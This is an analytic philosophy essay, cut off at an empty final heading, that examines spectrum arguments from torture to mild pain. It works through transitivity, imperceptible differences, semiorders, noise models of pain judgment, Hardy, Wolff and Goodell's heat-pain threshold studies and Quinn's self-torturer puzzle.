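# From mild pain to torture in small steps: imperceptible differences, continuity and the intermediate value theorem

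## The argument and its parts

In ethics, a spectrum argument links a terrible outcome to a trivial one through a long series of small changes. The best-known examples concern pain. The series begins with torture and ends with a mild pain, such as a hangnail or a speck of dust in the eye. Each later outcome involves slightly less intense pain than the one before it, but many more victims or a much longer duration. If each change makes things worse, then the last outcome, an enormous quantity of mild pain, should be worse than the torture. Most people find that hard to believe, and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how to resolve the conflict.

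The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, builds such a series out of hot water. One person sits in water at 200 degrees (presumably Fahrenheit, so just below boiling), and that is torture. Surely it is worse if 100 people sit in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still if 10,000 people sit in water at 199.98 degrees. If the series continues this way, the water ends up merely uncomfortable, with a great many people in it. The essay gives no end point, but if mild discomfort sets in at 110 degrees, the series has 9,000 steps. Each step multiplies the number of people by 100, so the last outcome has 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. No such crowd could exist, but the question is whether all that discomfort would be worse than one person's torture, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would.

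### Four claims that cannot all be true

A chain is a series of outcomes from torture to a mild pain, in which each pain is slightly less intense than the one before but has more victims or lasts longer. The argument has three premises, which conflict with one very common belief.

1. **Finite chain.** A finite number of slight reductions in intensity leads from a torture to a mild pain.
2. **Trade-off premise.** Enough extra victims, or enough extra time, always outweigh a slight reduction in intensity.
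3. **Transitivity.** Whenever one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.
4. **End judgment.** No amount of mild pain is worse than a torture.

Bentham's Bulldog calls the trade-off premise Replacement and sets the ratio at 100,000 victims to one, while Pummer (2018) calls it Tradeoffs.

To derive the contradiction, we number the outcomes in the chain from 0, the torture, to *n*, the mild pains. By the trade-off premise, we can choose the numbers of victims so that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Outcome 2 is worse than outcome 1, which is worse than the torture, so by transitivity outcome 2 is worse than the torture. In the same way, *n* − 1 applications of transitivity show that outcome *n* is worse than the torture. But outcome *n* contains only mild pains, and according to the end judgment no amount of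 those is worse than a torture. Anyone who accepts three of the four claims therefore has to reject the fourth.

Bentham's Bulldog lists only Replacement and transitivity as commitments, but the argument also depends on the chain being finite. Transitivity can extend a comparison across any finite number of steps, but not across infinitely many.

The trade-off premise also has to hold when many people feel the more intense pain. The second step of the water chain compares 100 people with 10,000. The natural way to compare them is to replace each of the 100 pains with 100 slightly milder ones and count each replacement as a change for the worse. This assumes that the badness of one person's pain doesn't depend on how many other people are in pain. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this assumption, arguing that what happens to eyes in distant galaxies doesn't make an irritated eye any better or worse.

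Finally, every comparison assumes that other things are equal, which people often forget. The torture leaves no traumatic memories and causes no dread beforehand. However long it lasts, the mild pain doesn't drive anyone mad, and nobody gets used to it (if they did, more of it might not be worse). The dust specks cause no car crashes.

### The older series

The argument's structure predates the dispute over transitivity. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, finds roughly similar examples in a 1936 article by the economist Roy Harrod, and Pummer credits Derek Parfit, in 1984, with arguably the first serious exploration of them. Stuart Rachels used such examples to argue against transitivity, which neither Harrod nor Parfit had done. Larry Temkin, who got the example from Rachels, published a version of it in 1996.

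In Rachels (1998), *Hedonic Value*, a doctoral thesis, the main series has 26 members, labelled A to Z, each of them one person's experience:

- A is 1 year of excruciating agony.
- B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain.
- C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that.
- D is 1 million years, and so on, with 100 times the duration at each of the 25 steps.
- Z is 10⁵⁰ years of pain that is, at each moment, only slightly worse than being unconscious.

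Rachels thinks each outcome worse than the one before it, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity, and he thinks Z is not worse than A. Anyone who doubts that 25 slight reductions could lead from agony to almost nothing may make the reductions somewhat larger, he adds, or use a hundred members instead of 26. (At the same exchange rate, a hundred members would bring the last duration to 10¹⁹⁸ years.)

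Temkin's version compares whole lives, all very long and worth living overall. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B contains four years of torture almost as intense, and each later life doubles the duration and eases the pain a little, until the pain is that of a hangnail. Temkin suggests that the hangnail might last thousands of years, but Norcross (1997) calculates in *Comparing Harms* that, if the lives run from A to Y, it lasts more than 16 million years in X and more than 32 million in Y.

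Rachels and Temkin place all the pain in a single life, whereas the water chain spreads it over many people. Rachels thinks this makes no difference to how much the pain matters. He compares two groups' pains by asking which set would be worse for one person to live through, one experience after another. Others may think it matters whether a burden falls on one person or on many, and the single-life version avoids that worry.

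Rachels prefers another example of his own, which uses no astronomical numbers. It is a series of nine headaches, each somewhat less intense than the one before. The first is an agonizing migraine that lasts 5 minutes. The next seven last 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, then 3, 6 and 12 hours, and the last is a day of pain slightly worse than unconsciousness. Rachels stipulates that the sufferer spends the rest of the day unconscious, so that nobody chooses the short migraine just to get on with life. Most of the migraine sufferers he talked to would still take the day-long headache.

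The small numbers make the end judgment easier to trust but the steps harder to accept. A day is 288 times as long as 5 minutes. If the badness of a pain is its badness per minute multiplied by the number of minutes, the migraine is worse than the day-long headache only if a minute of it is more than 288 times as bad as a minute of the headache. In that case the eight steps can't all be changes for the worse, since together they make the pain only 288 times as long. Rachels rejects this kind of arithmetic, so it doesn't refute him, but a reader who accepts it should look for the faulty step and has only eight to check.

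### Two uses of the same premises

Norcross follows the argument to its conclusion. He writes for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. One death, he suggests, is better than some large number of mutilations, those mutilations are better than a larger number of some lesser misfortune, and so on down through broken ankles and mild ankle sprains to mild headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than some finite number of mild headaches. A consequentialist must then accept that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough headaches. People who think that killing is wrong even when it produces the better outcome can accept the ranking and still refuse to kill. Norcross tries to make the conclusion easier to accept by pointing out that many of us think it is sometimes better to raise a speed limit for the convenience of many drivers, although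 a few more people will die.

The popular form of the question comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) he asked his readers to choose between fifty years of horrible torture for one person and a speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. The notation stands for a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Most of those who answered chose the specks. Yudkowsky chose the torture, and in *Circular Altruism* (2008) he defended his choice with a chain of steps, each of which reduces the torture slightly and multiplies the number of victims by a googol (10¹⁰⁰). Someone who finds every step worse but still prefers the specks has circular preferences, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that something has gone wrong with those preferences.

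You don't have to be a utilitarian to accept the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog names Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson as philosophers who accept it without having utilitarian sympathies.

Rachels and Temkin accept the finite chain, the trade-off premise and the end judgment, and they conclude that "worse than" is not transitive. Philosophers usually call the relation "intransitive", though, as Carlson points out, the claim is only that transitivity fails in some cases. Their premises are nearly the same as Norcross's, but they disagree with him about whether the end judgment or transitivity is better supported.

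Norcross challenges the end judgment by questioning how well we can imagine the lives Temkin compares. Two years of torture is a large part of any life we can imagine, but in a life of 32 million years it is equivalent to about 2.6 minutes in eighty years. He also doubts that anyone can imagine 32 million years of a hangnail. Yudkowsky's *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) makes a broader point about scope insensitivity, our tendency to respond too weakly to differences in number. People will pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. If our feelings change so little between 1 and 57, we have reason to distrust them when a comparison involves a number like 10⁵⁰.

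Rachels builds a case against his own view. Suppose that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and that a long pain is exactly as bad as its three-second parts added together. A year contains about ten million three-second spells (Rachels counts ten billion, a slip that doesn't affect the result). So ten million stretches of mild pain, each a million years long, would be worse than a year of agony. That is only 10¹³ years of mild pain, and Z lasts 10⁵⁰ years, so Z would be worse too. Rachels rejects the first supposition, but he admits that he can't settle that comparison by intuition. In favour of the judgment that Z is better than A, he offers that people who know severe pain overwhelmingly prefer Z, and that he still prefers it after reflecting on how long it lasts. He says he has no further argument.

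That is weak support for rejecting a principle as entrenched as transitivity. But scope insensitivity undermines the end judgment less than its critics suppose, because the later steps of the chain involve the same unimaginable numbers. Nobody can picture 10⁴⁸ or 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, so anyone who is sure that Z is worse than Y must be relying on the ratio of a hundred to one. We can at least grasp a ratio, so our judgments about the steps are probably more reliable than the end judgment, but it would be odd to distrust our feelings about Z in one comparison and trust them completely in the other.

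### Stimulus, felt intensity and badness

So far "less intense" has covered three things. The *stimulus* is the physical cause of a pain, such as the temperature of the water. *Felt intensity* is how much the pain hurts. *Badness* is how bad it is that it hurts. The water chain specifies only the stimulus, the trade-off premise concerns felt intensity, and the conclusion is about badness. Getting from one to the next requires extra assumptions.

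Each step in the water chain lowers the temperature by 0.01 degrees, but it doesn't follow that the pain eases by the same amount each time. Perhaps a 0.01-degree reduction makes no difference to the pain at 200 degrees and a little difference at 115. "The same amount" is also ambiguous. Norcross notes that the step from 10 to 5 equals the step from 15 to 10 if we compare differences, and the step from 20 to 10 if we compare ratios.

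The link between felt intensity and badness is just as open. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a graph of a pain's badness against its intensity. Anyone who thinks torture is infinitely worse than a mild pain has to draw a line that stays finite up to some intensity and then jumps to infinity. Bentham's Bulldog finds such a jump incredible. Even if it is, smooth falls in the water's temperature and in how much it hurts don't rule it out.

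### What a judge of the argument has to ask

The argument resembles a sorites, or heap paradox, which repeats a small, seemingly harmless step until it reaches an absurd conclusion. For example, if taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. Rachels denies that his series is a sorites, because each of its steps makes things worse, whereas losing one hair makes no difference to whether a man is bald. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, draws the same conclusion about Temkin's version.

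The argument depends on four claims. The first is that the steps are possible. Bentham's Bulldog describes the difference at each step as undetectable, and some critics reply that no chain of imperceptible steps could lead from agony to mild discomfort. The second is that the steps eventually reach mild pain. Pain can ease at every step and still never become mild if the reductions keep shrinking. The third is that, for a pain of any intensity in the chain, some number of slightly milder pains is worse. A single exception would break the chain, however plausible the other steps are. The fourth is that the steps can be joined, so that thousands of small changes for the worse add up to one large one.

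## Can two pains differ without the difference being felt?

The water chain is persuasive largely because its steps are so small. Hardly anyone could tell water at 200 degrees from water at 199.99, so it seems absurd that the difference could matter more than a hundredfold increase in victims. But "imperceptible" is ambiguous. It may mean that the cooler water hurts exactly as much as the hotter, or that it hurts a little less, but by too little for anyone to notice. When a reader doubted that a chain of imperceptible steps was possible, Bentham's Bulldog chose the second meaning in a follow-up essay, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*.

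The choice matters because a step with no felt difference doesn't make the pain any milder. Such a step is easy to accept, since the same pain for more people is plainly worse, and Bentham's Bulldog says roughly this to a reader who objected that slightly cooler water may not hurt any less. But if every step were like this, the last pain in the chain would be as bad as the first. So some steps must lower the felt intensity. If those steps are also imperceptible, one pain can be milder than another without the sufferer noticing, which can look incoherent.

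### Having a pain and judging it

On a common view, a pain can't be worse than it feels, because how it feels is all there is to it. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability and Sameness of Appearance*, states the general idea that how things appear to someone having an experience determines the character of the experience, or perhaps simply is its character. Everett (1996), in *Qualia and vagueness*, argues that the usual answers to the heap paradox rely on a gap between a definite reality and the way it appears to us. Because qualia, the felt qualities of experience, would allow no such gap, he concludes that there are no qualia.

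If Everett is right that there is no gap, then it seems that two pains that strike the sufferer as equal must be equal, and that an unnoticed difference in felt intensity is a contradiction.

This argument needs two premises, and only one of them is obvious. The obvious one is that a pain hurts exactly as much as it feels as if it hurts. The other is that anyone who has had two pains knows whether they felt alike. A difference between two pains is not a third sensation that comes along with them. The sufferer feels one pain, then another, and has to remember the first in order to compare them. Memory and attention can fail at that point even if each pain was, while it lasted, exactly as it felt. (In the water chain nobody gets as far as comparing, since different people sit in the water at each temperature. An unnoticeable difference there can only be one that a person would miss if she tried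 both.)

Delia Graff, who later published as Delia Fara, gives examples from vision in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997). A friend whom she sees daily asks whether she looks different, and Graff can't find any change. Then the friend mentions that she has lightened her hair, and Graff sees that the colour does look different from yesterday's. It would be odd to say that the hair began to look different only at that moment. It looked different all along, but Graff hadn't noticed, which was a failure of thought rather than sight. She treats the hour hand of a clock in the same way. After five minutes we suddenly realise that the hand has moved, and a sudden change in what we believe explains this better than a sudden change in how the hand looks.

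Pain seems to work like this too. A headache eases over an afternoon, and at five o'clock you realise it is much better, although you never noticed it improving.

The hair example shows that a person can have an experience without noticing what it is like. Given that, it would be surprising if every difference between two experiences were large enough for someone to find. But the example doesn't prove everything the chain requires, because Graff could see the change once she knew where to look, whereas nobody could pick out a difference of 0.01 degrees even after a hint.

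### When A matches B and B matches C

If small differences escape notice, then being indistinguishable is not transitive. A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A and C are easy to tell apart. Economists met the same problem with preferences, and the standard treatment comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce. His *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) replaced the usual assumption that indifference is transitive with a weaker one that allows for limited discrimination.

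*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) reproduces his example, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is given 401 cups. The first has one cube, and each of the others has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The drinker will be indifferent between any cup and the next, but not between the first and the last.

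A *semiorder* is the structure that such judgments have when things go well. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes simplified Luce's definition in 1958 to three conditions. Applied to the relation "noticeably worse than" among pains, they are:

1. No pain is noticeably worse than itself.
2. If W is noticeably worse than X, and Y is noticeably worse than Z, then W is noticeably worse than Z or Y is noticeably worse than X.
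3. If W is noticeably worse than X, and X is noticeably worse than Y, then any other pain Z is either noticeably milder than W or noticeably worse than Y.

Scott and Suppes proved that a relation on a finite set meets these conditions exactly when we can give each item a number *u* and choose a fixed margin δ such that

x is noticeably worse than y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

For example, suppose pains A, B and C have the values 10, 10.7 and 11.4, and the margin for a noticeable difference is 1. Then B is not noticeably worse than A, and C is not noticeably worse than B, but C is noticeably worse than A because it exceeds A by 1.4.

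This does not help Rachels and Temkin, who deny that "worse than" is transitive. *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment* (van Rooij 2011) points out that the strict relation in a semiorder is still transitive. If C exceeds B by more than the margin, and B exceeds A by more than the margin, then C exceeds A by more than twice the margin. The relation "not noticeably different from" is not transitive, but small differences between the underlying numbers still add up as usual.

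The example also shows how a third pain can reveal a difference that direct comparison misses. Nobody can tell A from B by trying one after the other. But C is noticeably worse than A and not noticeably worse than B, so someone who tries all three can infer that A and B differ. Van Rooij traces this idea of indirect discrimination to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and to Luce. The comparison with C is some evidence that A and B feel different, because if they felt exactly alike, it would be hard to see why C is noticeably worse than only one of them. It isn't conclusive, since B might feel one way after A and another way before C.

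### Could appearances be transitive after all?

In her thesis, Graff (later Fara) imagines thirty colour patches in a row, the first of which looks red and the last orange, while each looks the same as its neighbours. If two patches look the same and one looks red, surely the other looks red too. Applying that principle twenty-nine times leads to the conclusion that the last patch looks red. Most philosophers concluded that something is wrong with the principle or with our talk of looks. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (Fara 2001), the article that grew out of this part of the thesis, she takes the principle to be a truism and denies that such a row exists. If looking the same is transitive, then in any row that runs from red to orange, two neighbours somewhere look different, whether or not anyone notices.

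The principle is as compelling for pain as it is for colour. If two pains feel exactly the same and one of them is agonizing, so is the other.

Graff imagines an observer, Olivia, who views the patches two at a time and reports each pair as alike. Graff argues that these reports do not show that looking the same is non-transitive, because patch 15 may look one way next to patch 14 and another way next to patch 16. Similarly, if Michael was taller than Graham in 1990, Graham was taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan was taller than Michael in 1995, nobody would conclude that "taller than" is non-transitive.

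The objection is stronger for pain, because laboratories usually deliver painful stimuli one after another, and one pain can affect how the next feels. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, give an example using a dial that controls an electric current, which they borrow from a puzzle of Warren Quinn's. Suppose that a woman who goes straight from setting 0 to setting 750 reports "great pain" in 51 trials out of 100 and "very great pain" in the other 49. When she goes straight from 0 to 751, the two figures change places. But when she switches back and forth between 750 and 751, she reports each level half the time at both settings. Her reports therefore differ between the two settings when each follows 0, but not when she compares them directly. Voorhoeve and Binmore add that her memory of one shock might shift towards the next,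 so that she would think they had felt the same even when they hadn't.

Graff argues from the case of an observer with terrible eyesight, borrowed from Michael Dummett, who can't distinguish the positions of two clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. He looks at three translucent hands, a red one at twelve o'clock, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. To him the yellow hand looks to be in the same place as the red one, so he sees orange there, and in the same place as the blue one, so he sees green there. But red and blue look to be in different places, so the yellow hand looks to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible, and that if looking the same were not transitive for us, we would be just like him, only with sharper eyes.

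I doubt that this carries over to pain without help.

The three hands are seen together, whereas pains of different strengths usually come one after another. It isn't absurd for a pain to seem to match both yesterday's and tomorrow's. The argument would need three pains at the same time, say in three fingers, with the middle one seeming to have two intensities at once.

Graff's conclusion implies that either our powers of discrimination are infinite or experience never changes continuously. She finds it sensible to accept the second. She suggests that, for all we can tell, a colour spectrum looks like a million very narrow stripes, each slightly different from the next, and we fail to notice the jumps. Pain might ease in the same way. If the water chain had 9,000 steps and felt intensity had only 1,000 levels, at least 8,000 of the steps would make no felt difference, and the others would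 each lower the pain by a level or so.

Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply that the truism doesn't require looking the same to be transitive. Patch 5 could match patch 6, and 6 could match 7, while 5 and 7 look different. All three could still look red, so the example is consistent with the principle that if two patches look the same and one is red, the other is too. They admit that this defence may fail for more exact descriptions, such as "looks exactly the same colour as patch 1", and the pain chain depends on exact comparisons of that kind.

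Chuard and Corry also defend the traditional argument from limited discrimination. Suppose that Winifred can't perceive any change smaller than some amount ε. An object changes twice, by three quarters of ε each time. She misses each change, but the total is one and a half times ε, which she can perceive. So the object looks the same at the start and the middle, and the same at the middle and the end, but different at the start and the end. Fara had objected that if changes smaller than ε could never change experience, people would be infallible about things that don't change, yet stationary objects sometimes seem to quiver. Chuard and Corry repair the rule by claiming only that a change smaller than ε can't change experience in the normal way.

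The repaired rule also has a problem. If neither the first change nor the second alters Winifred's experience, she ends with the experience she started with and has nothing to detect. Voorhoeve and Binmore use the example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts to show where the reasoning goes wrong. The meter's discrimination is limited, but as the voltage gradually rises, some tiny increase changes the reading from 0 to 1. Discrimination can therefore be limited without there being a fixed amount of change that always goes unregistered.

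One could avoid the problem by denying that sameness of experience is transitive, as Deutsch (2005) does in *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, citing the colour series. That is a serious drawback, because we then can't treat "how much it hurts" as a quantity that each pain has, and the chain needs such a quantity to descend. The wider dispute is still open. *Perceptual indiscriminability* defends an older proof by Crispin Wright that indiscriminability is not transitive, and Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, defends the same view with reservations, while *The phenomenal sorites and response dependence* supports Fara's view. A defender of the chain has reason to hope that Fara is right, because her position includes the differences in experience that the chain requires and that nobody notices.

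### A model with noise

Luce's margin is all or nothing: below it people never notice a difference, and above it they always do. Real judgments are less tidy, and a simple model captures this. Suppose that a pain of a given level registers as that level plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Someone compares two pains whose levels differ by *d* and picks the one that registered higher. The two errors are independent, so their difference has standard deviation s√2, and the chance of picking the stronger pain is

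Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With no difference the chance is 50 percent, a pure guess. It is 53 percent when d is 0.1s, 76 percent when d equals s, and 92 percent when d is 2s.

Someone who compares neighbouring pains in a chain with steps of 0.1s is close to guessing every time. No single step takes her from not noticing to noticing, but ten steps add up to a difference of s, which she gets right about three times in four, and twenty add up to a difference she rarely misses.

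The model also explains where semiorders come from. Psychologists often call a difference just noticeable if people detect it in 75 percent of comparisons, which here means a difference of about 0.95s. If three pains are spaced 0.6s apart, people pick the stronger of two neighbours 66 percent of the time, below the cut-off, and the stronger of the outer two 80 percent of the time, above it. The relation "not noticeably different" therefore fails to be transitive because of the 75 percent cut-off, even though the pain levels themselves are ordinary numbers.

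In this model, a difference that nobody notices still affects people's judgments. With steps of 0.1s, about 2,500 comparisons would give an 80 percent probability of showing, at the conventional 5 percent significance level, that people do better than chance. Under a strict margin like Luce's, they would be right only 50 percent of the time, however many comparisons they made.

The error might arise in the nerves, before there is any pain. Then the same water hurts more on one occasion than on another, and each pain is exactly as it feels. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe pain this way. They give each setting of the dial a probability distribution over levels of discomfort, and two settings feel the same only if their distributions are identical. One more notch might lower the chance of no discomfort from 82 to 81 percent and raise the chance of slight discomfort from 18 to 19 percent. Alternatively,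 the error might arise in memory or judgment, after the pain. Then the two pains do differ by a small, steady amount, and the sufferer misjudges them.

Someone who objects that a pain is exactly as it feels, and so that there are no unnoticed differences between individual pains, can still accept a chain of tiny steps, as long as each step changes the odds of the various levels of pain. The comparison at each step is then between groups rather than individual sufferers. With a difference of 0.1s, a person in the cooler water will be in more pain than a person in the hotter water 47 percent of the time, but across large groups the average pain will be slightly lower in the cooler water. The formula is the same whether the error arises before the pain or after it, so we could not tell which from a record of right and wrong answers.

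### Counting steps in the laboratory

In *Studies on Pain*, Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947) tried to count the noticeable steps between the faintest pain and the worst. For three seconds at a time, they focused the light of a 500-watt lamp on skin blackened with India ink, and they measured the radiation in millicalories per second per square centimetre. They took turns as subject and observer. The subject received a standard pulse twice, then three test pulses, and said from memory whether each test pulse was stronger than, weaker than or equal to the standard. The just-noticeable difference was the one that the subject recognised in two trials out of three. The researchers began on the forehead, but pulses above 500 millicalories damaged the skin, so they moved the strong ones to the forearm, where blisters were easier to treat.

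Pain began at about 220 millicalories. Near that threshold the subjects could detect a change of about 7, or 3 percent. The noticeable difference rose to 15 at an intensity of 330, to 60 at 480 and to 200 at 680. Above 680, which the researchers called the ceiling, stronger pulses caused no perceptibly greater pain. The noticeable differences added up to 21 steps from threshold to ceiling. There were ten steps of 7 millicalories, three of 10, five of 15, and then single steps of 30, 55 and 200. If the 3 percent figure had held up to the ceiling, as Weber's law predicts, there would have been about 38 steps. For comparison, the paper cites about 570 steps for brightness, from darkness to dazzle, and about 90 for warmth.

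The count is rough, especially at the top of the scale. When the researchers tested the last step on five people, three found 680 more intense than 480, and two could not tell them apart. Two trials out of three is also a lenient standard, since someone choosing at random among "stronger", "weaker" and "equal" would meet it about a quarter of the time, though the researchers averaged repeated measurements. They warned that, except in the best conditions, people can't distinguish pulses less than two steps apart, so they proposed a unit of two steps, the *dol*, which makes the maximum 10½ dols.

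The 21 steps are not 21 different pains either. If the ladder started at 223 millicalories instead of 220, each rung would fall between two of the old ones. The noise model supports the same conclusion. Suppose that people judged each of the 21 steps correctly 75 percent of the time, and that s were the same throughout. The range from threshold to ceiling would then be about 20s. If a chain of 200 equal steps covered that range, people would be right 53 percent of the time at each step. If the 9,000 steps of the water chain covered it in equal amounts, people would be right 50.06 percent of the time, and it would take about five million comparisons to show that they were not guessing.

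No laboratory could run that test. Hardy and colleagues left at least a minute between pulses because after-sensations confused the subjects. At that pace, even the 2,500 comparisons for a step of 0.1s would take more than 80 hours of painful pulses. Their subjects also improved with practice, and sometimes had to postpone a session because they couldn't concentrate as hard as the task required. A threshold measures how reliably people rank two pains under such conditions, and that depends on memory and attention as well as on the pains.

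The pains also changed in kind. Subjects felt pricking near the threshold, burning as well at about 320 millicalories, and above 480 they reported a deep ache that lasted for some seconds after the pulse. The ceiling applies to three seconds of heat on a patch of skin, and torture may well exceed it.

To turn the 21 steps into a scale of felt intensity, Hardy and colleagues assumed, following the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, that each noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. In the noise model, however, success in comparisons depends only on d/s, the size of the difference relative to the error. If s is larger for severe pains than for mild ones, which is possible when the heat is destroying nerve endings in the skin, then a barely noticeable step near the ceiling removes more pain than one near the threshold. Two chains with the same number of noticeable steps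 could therefore divide the pain between torture and discomfort very differently.

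## Worked cases with imperceptible steps: the self-torturer and the harmless torturers

Philosophers have imagined in some detail how a person could be taken from comfort to agony by unnoticeable steps, though nobody has done this to a volunteer. In the self-torturer case, a man takes the steps himself, for money. In the harmless torturers case, a thousand people each increase the pain of the same thousand victims by one step.

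### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn published the puzzle of the self-torturer in 1990. In the version in his collected papers, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), doctors fit a man with a portable device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current increases so little between neighbouring settings that he can't feel any difference in comfort. At the start of each week he may try out the settings freely, after which the dial returns to its previous setting. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting and receives $10,000. He may never turn it back. Settings far apart do feel different, and the highest ones hurt so much that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

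The 1,001 settings make 1,000 steps, so the whole series pays $10 million and takes 1,000 weeks, a little over 19 years.

Each week the man gains $10,000 and loses no comfort that he can feel, so he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000. Yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore circular, although each of them looks sensible. Quinn thought that most of us are like this man in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance. White (2017) gives the example of doughnuts. Today's doughnut brings a definite pleasure and no harm worth mentioning, but the harm from a long run of them outweighs the pleasures.

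From the top setting down, the dial forms a chain like the one from torture to a mild pain. The top setting is agony with $10 million. Each lower setting hurts slightly less than the one just above it, pays $10,000 less and looks worse overall, yet the bottom setting, with no pain and no money, is better than the top. The lost money corresponds to the extra victims in the water chain.

### Some steps must hurt more

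As in the water chain, at least one step must change the pain, or the man would still be comfortable at setting 1,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore make this point against Quinn, and the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) also says that settings he can't tell apart need not feel the same.

Quinn knew that comparison with a third setting can reveal a difference that a direct comparison misses. He wanted a case with steps too small even for that, and he thought it an open empirical question whether one could exist. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), prove that none can. Suppose the man can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart, even by comparing them with a third. Then if he can't tell some setting from one of two neighbours, he can't tell it from the other either. He can't tell 0 from 1, so he can't tell 0 from 2, and so he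 can't tell 0 from 3. Repeating this step up to 1,000 implies that he can't tell agony from no current at all, but he can. So somewhere on the dial, comparison with a more distant setting must reveal a difference between neighbours.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, use a similar point against Quinn. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their version, the man spends the trial period describing each setting many times, in different orders, as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on. He then receives a record of how often he used each phrase for each setting. The records for settings 0 and 1,000 differ, so the records for some pair of neighbouring settings must differ too. Perhaps he calls one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, which he can weigh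 against the $10,000.

In practice he could hardly find it, so he can know that some steps matter without ever learning which. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 3.7 and 4 percent at the conventional 5 percent significance level, he would need to describe each setting about 64,000 times.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and that the words he would use on other occasions don't create a felt difference now. That would be a good reply if each step affected only a single moment. But the device stays on for life, so each step affects years of moments, and he should want to know how often they are worse.

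### What a step costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that living with setting *n* is as bad for the man as losing 20*n*² dollars.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 250 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 500 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 | −$10,000,000 |

He should stop at 250. The 250th step costs him $9,980 and the 251st costs $10,020, but nobody could feel the difference between those two steps, so 250 won't look like the place to stop.

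Other figures would move the stopping point but not remove it. If each setting, together with its money, has some overall value, then the difference in value between setting 0 and setting 1,000 is the sum of the differences made by the 1,000 steps. If setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, that sum is negative, so at least one step must have made things worse, however harmless it seemed.

Arntzenius and McCarthy expect another $10,000 to matter less and less as the self-torturer grows richer, until even a slight pain outweighs it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that nothing guarantees this will happen before he reaches the point where he would give everything back. But if he can put a value on each setting, it must happen by then, because he can't reach a setting worse than 0 without having taken a step that left him worse off. Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply works only if the settings have no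 such values, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

Their objection about single choices is harder to answer. Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at some setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection, which will worsen his back by an amount he can't detect, and they will never repeat the offer. Surely he may accept. But according to standard decision theory, a step that isn't worth taking in the series isn't worth taking alone either, because the outcomes are the same. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good answer must let the self-torturer take any single step on its own while requiring him to stop somewhere in the series. They call this requirement Non-Segmentation.

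This is less obvious at Quinn's price of $10,000 a step. The table values the added pain of the last step at about $40,000, or $2.74 a day over forty years. Quinn's price is a quarter of that, and someone in agony could reasonably refuse to have the pain made slightly worse for that amount. At $100,000 a step, Barry should certainly accept, but the self-torturer should then also go all the way to the top, since the whole series would pay $100 million for pain valued at $20 million.

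Tenenbaum and Raffman prevent this by stipulating that, above some vague level of pain, no amount of money is enough compensation. Money can then compensate for the pain at the low settings but not at the high ones, and the change has to happen somewhere along a series of tiny steps. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild pain is worse than a torture faces the same difficulty in the chain.

They also give a case in which the steps are identical. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of cancer and gives the same pleasure. Standard theory then approves of smoking always or never, while it seems reasonable to smoke a few and quit. But if the chance is 1 in 100,000, smoking twenty a day for 27 years, or about 200,000 cigarettes, carries an 86 percent risk. If all that pleasure isn't worth that risk, then the pleasure of one cigarette is worth less than a 1 in 230,000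 risk, and each cigarette carries more than twice that. So even the first cigarette isn't worth smoking. It seems worth it because a chance of 1 in 100,000 is easy to treat as zero.

### Choosing by similarity

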